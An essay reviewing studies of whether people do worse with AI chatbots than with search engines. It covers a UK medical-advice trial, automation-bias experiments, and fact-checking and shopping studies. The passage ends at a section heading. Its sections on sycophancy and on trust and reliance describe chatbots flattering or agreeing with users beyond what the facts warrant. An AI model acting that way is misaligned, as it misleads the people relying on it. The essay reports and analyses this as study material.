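# Why people can do worse with an AI assistant than with a search engine, and whether dependence on agreeable answers reinforces itself

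## What does it mean to do worse with AI than with search?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that answers in conversation, and a chatbot is the product a user talks to. People who use a chatbot can do worse on a task than people who look things up in their usual way, even when the chatbot does well on the task by itself. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that models working alone named a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who mostly searched the internet or drew on what they knew, did better than the chatbot users.

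Doing "worse" with an AI assistant than with a search engine can mean several things, some of which have nothing to do with whether the assistant agrees with the user. One proposed explanation is that people come to trust an assistant that agrees with them, and that the agreement impairs their judgement.

### Four baselines

Researchers compare a person who has an AI assistant with four different things: the AI alone, the person unaided, the person with a search engine or their usual sources (the search baseline), and the person with a different AI. Take a fictional test of 100 questions with these average scores:

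| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chatbot A alone | 90 |
| People with a search engine | 72 |
| People with chatbot A | 65 |
| People with chatbot B | 61 |
| People unaided | 50 |

Users of chatbot A scored 15 points higher than unaided people, 7 points lower than people who searched, 25 points lower than the chatbot by itself, and 4 points higher than users of chatbot B. A headline about gain or loss therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparison it is based on.

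The right comparison depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone with a phone can usually search instead of asking a chatbot, so search is usually the fair baseline for everyday questions. The AI's score on its own is useful for deciding whether to involve a person at all. A trial of two chatbots can show which features help or hurt, such as whether a blunt version serves people better than an agreeable one, but people could still do worse with both than with a search engine.

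In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" to mean that a person with AI beats the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. In one experiment they discuss, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. In another task, classifying bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, though the scores alone don't establish this.

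Across 106 experiments, they found that people with AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data, and got 0.53 and -0.35. Only 171 of the newer analysis's 1,955 effect sizes bear on the -0.35 figure, and results varied widely between experiments. Both analyses compare people with AI to people alone and AI alone, so neither can settle whether chatbot users do worse than people who search.

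Many researchers call trials of AI assistance "uplift" studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that this word presumes an improvement, whereas a "treatment effect" can be negative or zero. It also criticises capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability that are supposed to trigger a response, for often not specifying whether the human baseline already includes AI help.

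### Three outcomes

Even with the same baseline, a study can measure how accurate people are while using the assistant, how capable they are once they no longer have it, or how well they judge themselves. One of these can improve while another gets worse.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with an AI assistant and 100 played without one. The assisted players finished that round with more discs, 27.26 against 21.52 out of 64. In later rounds, when nobody had an assistant, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success significantly higher than the other group did. The result doesn't show that the assistant made anyone a worse player, because the assisted group didn't do worse than the other group in the later rounds.

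Losing a skill is not always harmful. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accept that few people need to regret being slower at mental arithmetic, since calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about LLMs because the skills at risk are broad (critical reasoning, writing, judgement) and LLMs are not yet reliable across them.

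Self-judgement includes how accurately people estimate their own score, how fairly they see their part in a quarrel, and how well they know the strength of their reasons for a decision. Personal advice often has no known correct answer, so its accuracy is hard to measure, and researchers have to look instead at how it affects people's view of themselves.

### One question, asked two ways

Suppose a landlord has kept part of a tenant's deposit to repaint a faded wall, and she wants to know whether he is allowed to. With a search engine, she types something like "landlord deposit faded paint". She frames the question herself, but the query is so short that it includes hardly any of her side of the story. The engine makes a kind of selection by ranking the pages, but she decides which ones to open. She might read a tenants' charity's page, a letting agent's page and a forum thread, and find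 that they disagree. She then has to work out why. One page may be about another country, another may be out of date, and the letting agent has landlords as clients. She has to draw her own conclusion, and she may reason badly.

With a chatbot she is more likely to tell the story. She might write that the landlord is cheating her and ask whether she is right. She has again framed the question, but this time she has included an opinion that the model can agree or disagree with. Most consumer assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, search the web by default, according to *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026). The model fetches pages, adds them to the text it is working from and generates a reply. More elaborate systems also do part of the framing. CORA, a medical assistant built and tested by Chanda, Wies and colleagues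 in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), checks whether the passages it has retrieved are sufficient. If they are not, it rewords the query and searches again, and only then writes an answer with citations.

The model has selected the sources, compared them and written the conclusion. This saves the tenant a lot of work, and the answer may well be better than the one she would have reached herself. But she may never see that the charity and the letting agent disagree, which would have made her check further.

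Citations let readers check an answer against its sources, but Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that they work only partly, even for doctors reading about their own field. Their 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician dropped the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated whether the citations supported the answer, so the errors that seemed well supported may simply have been the more plausible ones.

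The distinction between search and chat is also less clear than it used to be. Search engines now often show an AI-generated summary above the links, so in a comparison of the two, a "search" group that reads only the summary is partly a chat group.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is the user's belief that the assistant is capable and honest, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's answers. The two are related, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, regardless of how much they trust it.

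Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting or missing right ones. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did both. They gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they started out right and CORA was wrong, and they failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they started out wrong and CORA was right. Under-reliance can be the more common error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups discounted correct advice from a decision aid more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

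*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) shows that counts like these record only outcomes. A user who weighed the advice carefully but got unlucky is counted the same as one who copied it without reading it.

Dependence is continued reliance that the user finds hard to replace because their skill, effort or other sources of advice have declined. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a failure in a particular instance and overdependence as a pattern over time, and note that either can arise without the other. For example, a person might depend heavily on an assistant that is nearly always right. Dependence is harmful when it leaves the user worse off than an available alternative would, so judging whether it is harmful requires choosing an alternative to compare it with.

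Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant. If the tenant is right about her deposit, a reply that agrees with her is not sycophantic. Sycophancy that affirms her conduct, perspective or self-image, rather than a factual claim, is called social sycophancy.

High trust is not a fault under any of these definitions. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, a user who believes this is correct and will usually do well to act on that belief. Problems arise when the user's belief doesn't match the assistant's reliability, or when a general belief about the assistant doesn't fit the case at hand. Lowering everyone's trust would reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* draws a similar lesson from older research on automation, that appropriate reliance depends on knowing what a system can and can't do, and that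 more trust can't replace this knowledge.

### The automated cockpit

Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. They call it automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In a well-known experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid.

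*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did.

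Aided people missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while unaided people missed 0.18. Aviation Today (2000) reported these rates as 41% and 3%. These misses were errors of omission, where people overlook something because the machine has not flagged it. Aided people also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

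People using the aid guessed, on average, that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it when they shouldn't have, so excessive trust is not an obvious explanation.

The aided group nevertheless did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it worked properly. Aided participants did worse on the events the aid got wrong, so the overall result depends on how often it fails. On these averages, their lead would vanish if the aid failed on about a fifth of events instead of 12 in 100, assuming nobody became more watchful as a result.

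Medical studies have repeatedly found this pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students wrote prescriptions with a correct aid, a faulty one or none. On simple cases, they missed 38.3% fewer errors with the correct aid than with none, and 33.3% more with the faulty one. Expertise protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

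None of these aids held a conversation or took the user's side. The cockpit aid's wrong instructions contradicted the gauges, and people followed most of them anyway. A machine can lead people into error without agreeing with them, so anyone who blames agreeable answers for chatbot users' poor results has to show what the agreement adds.

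## Why did people with a chatbot identify fewer illnesses than people using their usual sources?

In 2024 Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they were ill. Each participant read up to two short cases. For each case, they chose what kind of care to seek and named the illnesses that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot at least once per case, with one group using OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Meta's Llama 3 and one Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers collected data until each group had produced 600 responses.

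Three doctors wrote the ten cases and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). In the haemorrhage case, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Every case also included unnecessary details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

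Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the illnesses that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. A participant was right if any illness they named was on the list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. But participants named only 1.33 illnesses on average, so most of them in effect gave a single answer.

### A loss and a tie

The control group's odds of naming a relevant illness were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Chatbot users succeeded in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so the odds ratio implies that the control group succeeded in at most about 48%. The gap was statistically significant for each of the three chatbots. The control group was also better at naming "red flag" illnesses, the more serious possibilities on the doctors'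 lists.

No chatbot's users differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, about 43% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random among the five options. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

The published summaries don't clearly separate these two results. Bean and colleagues write in their abstract that chatbot users were "no better than the control group" on both outcomes, which could mean that they did equally well or worse. The press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger claim in its headline, which describes chatbots as "less helpful than search engines for medical advice". That is fair for identifying illnesses but too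 strong for choosing care. Choosing care arguably matters more to a patient, since treatment depends on reaching the right service, and chatbot users did not do measurably worse at it than the control group.

On their project page, Bean and colleagues add that people are better off using online searches "or our own judgment". The trial can't support the claim about judgment, because no group had to manage without help. Some people in the control group relied on what they already knew, but they chose to, perhaps because they recognised the illness.

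### What the control group used

Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants' comments suggest that people who started with a search engine often ended up on the NHS site too. AI summaries above search results were still in limited use at the time, so the group's searches were closer to traditional search than they would be if the experiment were repeated today.

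The control group still only approximated plain search. Not everyone followed the instructions, and Bean and colleagues analysed people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they used. Their figures therefore describe the effect of telling people to use a chatbot. If some people in the control group used a chatbot anyway, or some chatbot users also searched, the true difference between the tools could be larger than the one measured.

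The quality of the NHS website also matters. It is free and well known, and British participants would have had little trouble finding it. In a country without an equivalent, people using their usual sources might do worse. The doctors also drafted the cases from British clinical guidance, which may have helped people who were reading British health pages. But I would expect that advantage to extend to the choice of care, since the five options followed the structure of the NHS, and the groups tied on that choice.

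Web access did not close the gap. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers, which is why the researchers included it, but its users named between 0.34 and 0.43 relevant illnesses per response, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 in the control group. Users of the other two chatbots scored between these two groups.

### Where the right answers disappeared

The models nearly always named a relevant illness when the researchers gave them the full text of a case and asked them the same questions. They named one much less often in conversation with participants, and the participants themselves named one even less often.

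| Model | Model alone named a relevant illness | Model named one while talking to a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, from the model alone to the conversation, was 29 points for GPT-4o, 32 for Llama 3 and 18 for Command R+. The second drop, from the conversation to the participant's answer, was at least 31 points for every model and at least 38 for Command R+. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points, so the two drops could be equal for GPT-4o and Llama 3.

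Missing information explains part of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, but in the other nine they never did. One person with the gallstones case told Command R+ about a pain but left out its location, severity and frequency, details that might have pointed to gallstones.

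Participants also asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. This kind of question steers the model toward discussing stress, when an open question about possible causes would give it more chance to mention the right one.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another instance, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

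Two participants given the haemorrhage case both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to one of them. To the other it suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark, quiet room, according to the transcript printed in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, and it partly is, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, but a participant with no medical training would have had no particular reason to mention it. Even so, a doctor who heard the shorter account would probably have worried about meningitis, which was also on the answer key, and would have asked how the headache started.

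Part of the first drop may also come from how the researchers made the comparison. They asked the models working alone to name all the relevant conditions, which encourages a list, and counted an answer as correct if one condition matched. When a participant asked only what to do about a headache, the model may have given sensible advice without naming an illness, partly because the participant hadn't asked for one.

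### Simulated patients

The researchers also ran the experiment with a separate copy of GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it the case, told it to use lay language and keep its messages reasonably short, and had it consult each of the three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant illness in 60.7% of conversations, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. They chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations.

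Simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares real and simulated customers dealing with an automated service agent. In its example, a simulated customer supplies a full name, an email address, an order number and a date at once, while a real customer typically asks for help with a return under "Sarah". Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers and up to 77.8% of the simulated ones.

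Still, the simulated patients in the medical trial fell far short of the 94.9% that the models averaged on their own. No human was involved, so human carelessness can't fully explain the gap. Discussing a case in short, non-technical messages seems to lower accuracy even when both parties are language models.

Cheaper tests of chatbots, using simulated patients or exam questions, were poor guides to how real participants did. There was no relationship between how hard an illness was for simulated patients to identify and how hard it was for real participants. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical licensing questions about the same illnesses, and in several cases they scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%.

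### Failing to use good suggestions

The second drop occurred when participants left out a relevant illness that the chatbot had already suggested. The chatbots suggested 2.21 illnesses per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the illnesses participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct. Someone choosing suggestions at random would be right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

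Wrong answers weren't penalized, so a participant who trusted the chatbot completely could have copied down every illness it mentioned. This person would have been marked right whenever the conversation contained a relevant illness, which was about 66% to 73% of the time. That is far above what participants with a chatbot actually scored, and well above the control group, which scored 48% at most.

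I don't think this makes blind trust a good policy. About two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong, and a real patient who took them all seriously could end up frightened or in the wrong clinic. But it counts against the idea that people did badly because they believed whatever the chatbot told them. They lost marks by leaving out correct suggestions, which is under-reliance. When they kept a wrong suggestion instead, they were also over-relying. Both mistakes could come from being unable to tell which suggestions were correct.

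The transcripts and comments show that participants' attitudes to the chatbot varied. Two seem to have treated it as a person when they explained their choices, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. In one conversation about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms and the participant led it back to the right conclusion.

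One result gives some support to the idea of harmful dependence. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming illnesses. Bean and colleagues found no such difference in willingness for the other two chatbots. The GPT-4o result suggests that a tool can leave people with a good impression even when they perform worse than they would have with their usual sources. With only two cases per person, the trial could not show whether that impression would have brought them back.

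Bean and colleagues measured neither dependence nor sycophancy. Sycophancy may well have occurred, for instance when someone asked whether their symptoms were just stress, but nobody counted how often a model went along with a mistaken suggestion. The conversations are public, so other researchers could count this.

### Why search did better

The two drops explain why participants did worse than the chatbot alone, but not why they did worse than the control group. People who search also overlook symptoms and pick the wrong explanation from a page of possibilities. Explaining the control group's advantage would require a record of what its members typed, which pages they opened and which illnesses those pages mentioned, but the published analysis covers only the chatbot conversations in that detail.

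A plausible guess is that search works better than a chatbot when the user's description is incomplete. Someone who types "bad headache stiff neck" may land on a page that lists several causes and the accompanying symptoms that need urgent attention. They can compare that list with the case and notice that the headache was sudden. A chatbot given the same few words may tailor its answer to them, offering a couple of likely causes without mentioning sudden onset. If this is right, the page helps because it was written for everyone with a headache, so it covers symptoms the user left out.

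Low effort could have made this worse. Participants earned £2.25, and none of them had the headache. The control group had no more at stake, so low effort can explain the gap only if it hurts results more in a chat than in a search. It might, because an unhelpful first message affects the rest of the conversation. People who were really ill might do better or worse, because fear could lead them to describe their symptoms at length or to forget half of them.

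Dropouts are a less likely explanation. After reaching the main task, 20 people left the control group and between 25 and 30 left each chatbot group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers replaced 98 participants in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups because of technical failures, but the failures did not affect the Command R+ group, which also did worse than the control group.

### Other trials of medical advice

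As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of this trial or repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. The three models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether the public would benefit. The models already named a relevant illness nearly every time on their own, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped with that part of the task. To improve people's results, a newer model would have to ask better questions or present its answer in a way that people could use.

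Other studies test parts of the explanation. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues entered patients' symptoms into ChatGPT and Ada, a symptom-checking app, so that participants could not leave any out. In March 2024 they showed each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 accounts that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada and chose again.

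Accuracy with Ada rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, but with ChatGPT it barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. This seems to be because ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious. When self-care was the right choice, 16.3% of the ChatGPT group chose it before reading the advice and 8.1% chose it afterward. Supplying all the symptoms was therefore not enough to improve decisions about care.

This fits the British trial, where the groups tied on choosing the right level of care. The models working alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so they could help less with that choice than with naming illnesses. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of such decisions and found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The ranges overlap, so even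 someone who followed a model's advice exactly might not gain much.

The German participants also ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, at least from Ada. Of the 170 who started out wrong and saw correct advice from the app, 107 failed to switch to the right answer, while 8 of the 29 who started out right and saw incorrect advice gave up the right answer. The trial had no search group, so it can't show whether Ada would have done better than the NHS website or its German equivalents.

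*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much better result from a trial in which 68 medical students worked through cases. Staff made sure that the students with a language model entered all the case information with a standard prompt. These students chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Complete information and medical training probably both helped, and people without a model have little chance of identifying a rare disease. Bean and colleagues used common illnesses and acknowledge that results might differ for rare ones.

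Members of the public can't be expected to know which facts a doctor would want. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) introduces the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between the tidy cases in medical tests and what patients type. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

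A chatbot can also take a history. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four gathered more information before settling on a diagnosis, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose. Diagnoses from these four versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than those from the user-led version, judged against the diagnoses participants said a clinician had given them. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard ones.

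This is good evidence that an interview reduces the first drop. Breda and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, go further and attribute the fall in Bean and colleagues' trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. The trial's figures don't support that, because at least as much of the fall came after the chatbot had named a relevant illness as before. Breda and colleagues also scored the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses, so their results don't show whether users would have picked the right one.

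*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States through the Google Health app. The trial compared two versions of a chatbot that used structured steps to prepare people for a doctor's appointment with a third version that had minimal instructions. People who used the structured versions were more likely to say they felt prepared, confident about what to ask and willing to use the tool again. Because the control was also a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether an hour on a good health website would have prepared people just as well.

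## On which other tasks has AI assistance lost to search, and on which has it won?

Outside medicine, researchers have compared AI assistance with search on fact-checking, shopping, coursework, political knowledge and laboratory work. Most found no statistically significant difference in average performance. But two experiments looked separately at the questions the AI tended to get wrong, and on those questions people with AI did much worse than people who searched.

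### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other online workers had written the claims from Wikipedia, trying to fool the people checking them. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, and every claim took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify.

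The participants worked in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, chosen by a retrieval program as a stand-in for a search engine. A third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. Si and colleagues generated these explanations with GPT-3.5 in July and August 2023, giving it the same ten paragraphs, so the experiment compares reading sources with reading a model's account of them. Participants didn't have to think of search terms or decide which websites to trust, which makes the test more controlled but less realistic than real searching.

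People judged 59% of claims correctly with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. On these figures, ChatGPT looks like the better tool.

However, ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. On those claims, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 54% for people given the paragraphs and 49% for people with no help. On the claims ChatGPT got right, people were right 87% of the time with its explanations, 79% with the paragraphs and 61% with no help.

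Si and colleagues report that ChatGPT's readers scored significantly lower than the unaided group. The gap between 35% and 54% is less certain because each group had only 16 people, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. The claims ChatGPT got wrong were harder in general, since people with the paragraphs did worse on them too, but difficulty can't explain why ChatGPT's readers did worse than the unaided group.

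The overall tie therefore depended on how often ChatGPT was right. People scored 8 points higher with its explanations than with the paragraphs on claims it got right, and 19 points lower on claims it got wrong. At those rates, the two tools would tie if ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time. It was right 78% of the time when it had the Wikipedia paragraphs and 59.5% of the time when it didn't, so people using the version without sources would probably have done worse than people reading the paragraphs, assuming they trusted it just as much.

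When people rejected wrong explanations, the most common reason, in 40.7% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American politician Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details showing that the claim was true. Readers had much less reason to doubt a wrong explanation that was consistent. Several participants said they knew nothing about the topic, so they accepted ChatGPT's answer.

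People with the explanations reported less confidence than people with the paragraphs, both when they were right and when they were wrong. They may have followed ChatGPT because they had nothing better, rather than because they were convinced.

Giving people both the explanation and the paragraphs did not solve the problem. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the paragraphs, but they were right on only 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. The groups are too small to be sure that seeing the verdict caused the difference. Another group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. They were right on 56% of the claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but on only 73% of those where it had been right, so they lost much of the benefit of a correct answer.

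### Choosing a delivery van

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found a larger loss on a simpler task. In spring 2023 they asked 90 people in the United States to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between two sport utility vehicles, five times. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. Some participants had a search engine built on Bing. The other 51 had a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly but could not refer back to earlier ones.

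The first four comparisons were easy for the model. People using it chose correctly 95.3% of the time and people using search 92.3%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with the seats folded. On this comparison, 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using search, a highly significant difference.

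On the hard question, all 27 people who got a wrong answer from the model chose the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who got a right answer chose the right one, so users were exactly as accurate as the model. Nobody who got a wrong measurement asked about it again, even though the figure was strangely small for such a large vehicle.

The tool always gave the same reply to the same words, so whether someone got a right or wrong answer depended on how they phrased the question. Among people who sent only one query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's question, while those who got a right answer had tended to rewrite it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries got correct answers to all of them.

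Overall, people chose correctly about 86% of the time with the model and 92% with search, a gap that arose because the researchers put a known error into one comparison out of five. If the model had made an error on only one comparison in 16, its small lead on the easy comparisons, if that lead is real, would have cancelled out the loss, and a study reporting only the average would have found no difference. People who used the model for the faulty comparison would still have been half as likely to choose correctly as those who used search.

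The participants don't seem to have noticed the errors, since both groups rated their results as about equally reliable. People using the model rated the experience 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for search, and they finished each comparison in about half the time.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. A language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text it generates. Their tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one version also coloured the other measurements green. This time all 120 participants used GPT-3, an older model that exposed these probabilities, so there was no search group. On the hard comparison, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with red and green.

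The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask again. Among those who began the hard comparison with a full question, 15 of the 31 who saw the highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text. Even so, more than 40% of people shown the highlighting still chose the wrong vehicle. The design also favoured the warning. The researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison, so a second question was almost bound to help. They had also chosen an error to which the model gave a low probability. If a model gives a wrong figure a high probability, this scheme leaves it unmarked or even colours it green.

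### Where AI came out ahead

The largest win for AI also comes from shopping. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes an experiment with 1,503 people in the United States. Each person was asked to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. The researchers randomly assigned them either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool, and everyone could visit other websites. Among those choosing a theme park, 59% of ChatGPT users chose the best park, compared with 39% of Google users. ChatGPT users were also faster.

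Guessing at random among the three parks would be right 33% of the time, so Google users hardly did better than chance. The institute explains that the relevant information about theme parks was harder to find. Much of ChatGPT's advantage may therefore come from how badly search performed on this task. In the vehicle experiment, search users could find a page listing the measurements and were right more than 90% of the time, so the model had little room to do better.

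The result is somewhat uncertain, partly because the institute's summary gives neither the version of ChatGPT nor the test statistics. The institute says ChatGPT users were significantly more likely to choose correctly. The experiment appears to be the one in *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that conversational search does not significantly outperform web search. The institute's account probably deserves more weight because its own researchers ran the experiment, but the size of the win is best treated as provisional.

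Participants still said they would rather use Google in future, which the institute attributes to habit and trust. By contrast, some people in the Oxford medical trial had a good impression of a chatbot after doing worse with it. People evidently don't choose tools by how accurate their own answers were with them, which is unsurprising when they don't know their scores.

Two small studies of students at United International University in Dhaka also favour AI. In *Rethinking Search*, Sayeedi, Haque and colleagues (2025) gave 12 students academic tasks such as summarising an article and drafting a formal email. Students who used only GPT averaged 83%, those who used only Google 78%, and those who used both 90%. In *Search in Transition*, Rahman, Hossen and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students practice tasks for English tests. The averages were 88% with AI alone, 80% with search alone and 90%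 with both.

These samples are too small to support any conclusion about which tool is better. Eight of Sayeedi and colleagues' 12 students were in a fourth group that switched freely between tools, which left four students for the other three groups. The comparison between GPT and Google therefore involves at most three students, and one student's unusually high score could account for the whole gap. Rahman and colleagues don't give their group sizes, and neither team reports a significance test for accuracy.

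In both studies the researchers also sorted students by the tools they used during the tasks, so students who used only GPT may have differed from the others in ability or experience. A chatbot can do several of the tasks, such as drafting and paraphrasing, by itself, so a high score on those may reflect the chatbot's writing more than the student's judgement.

### Ties, and a task that few people finished

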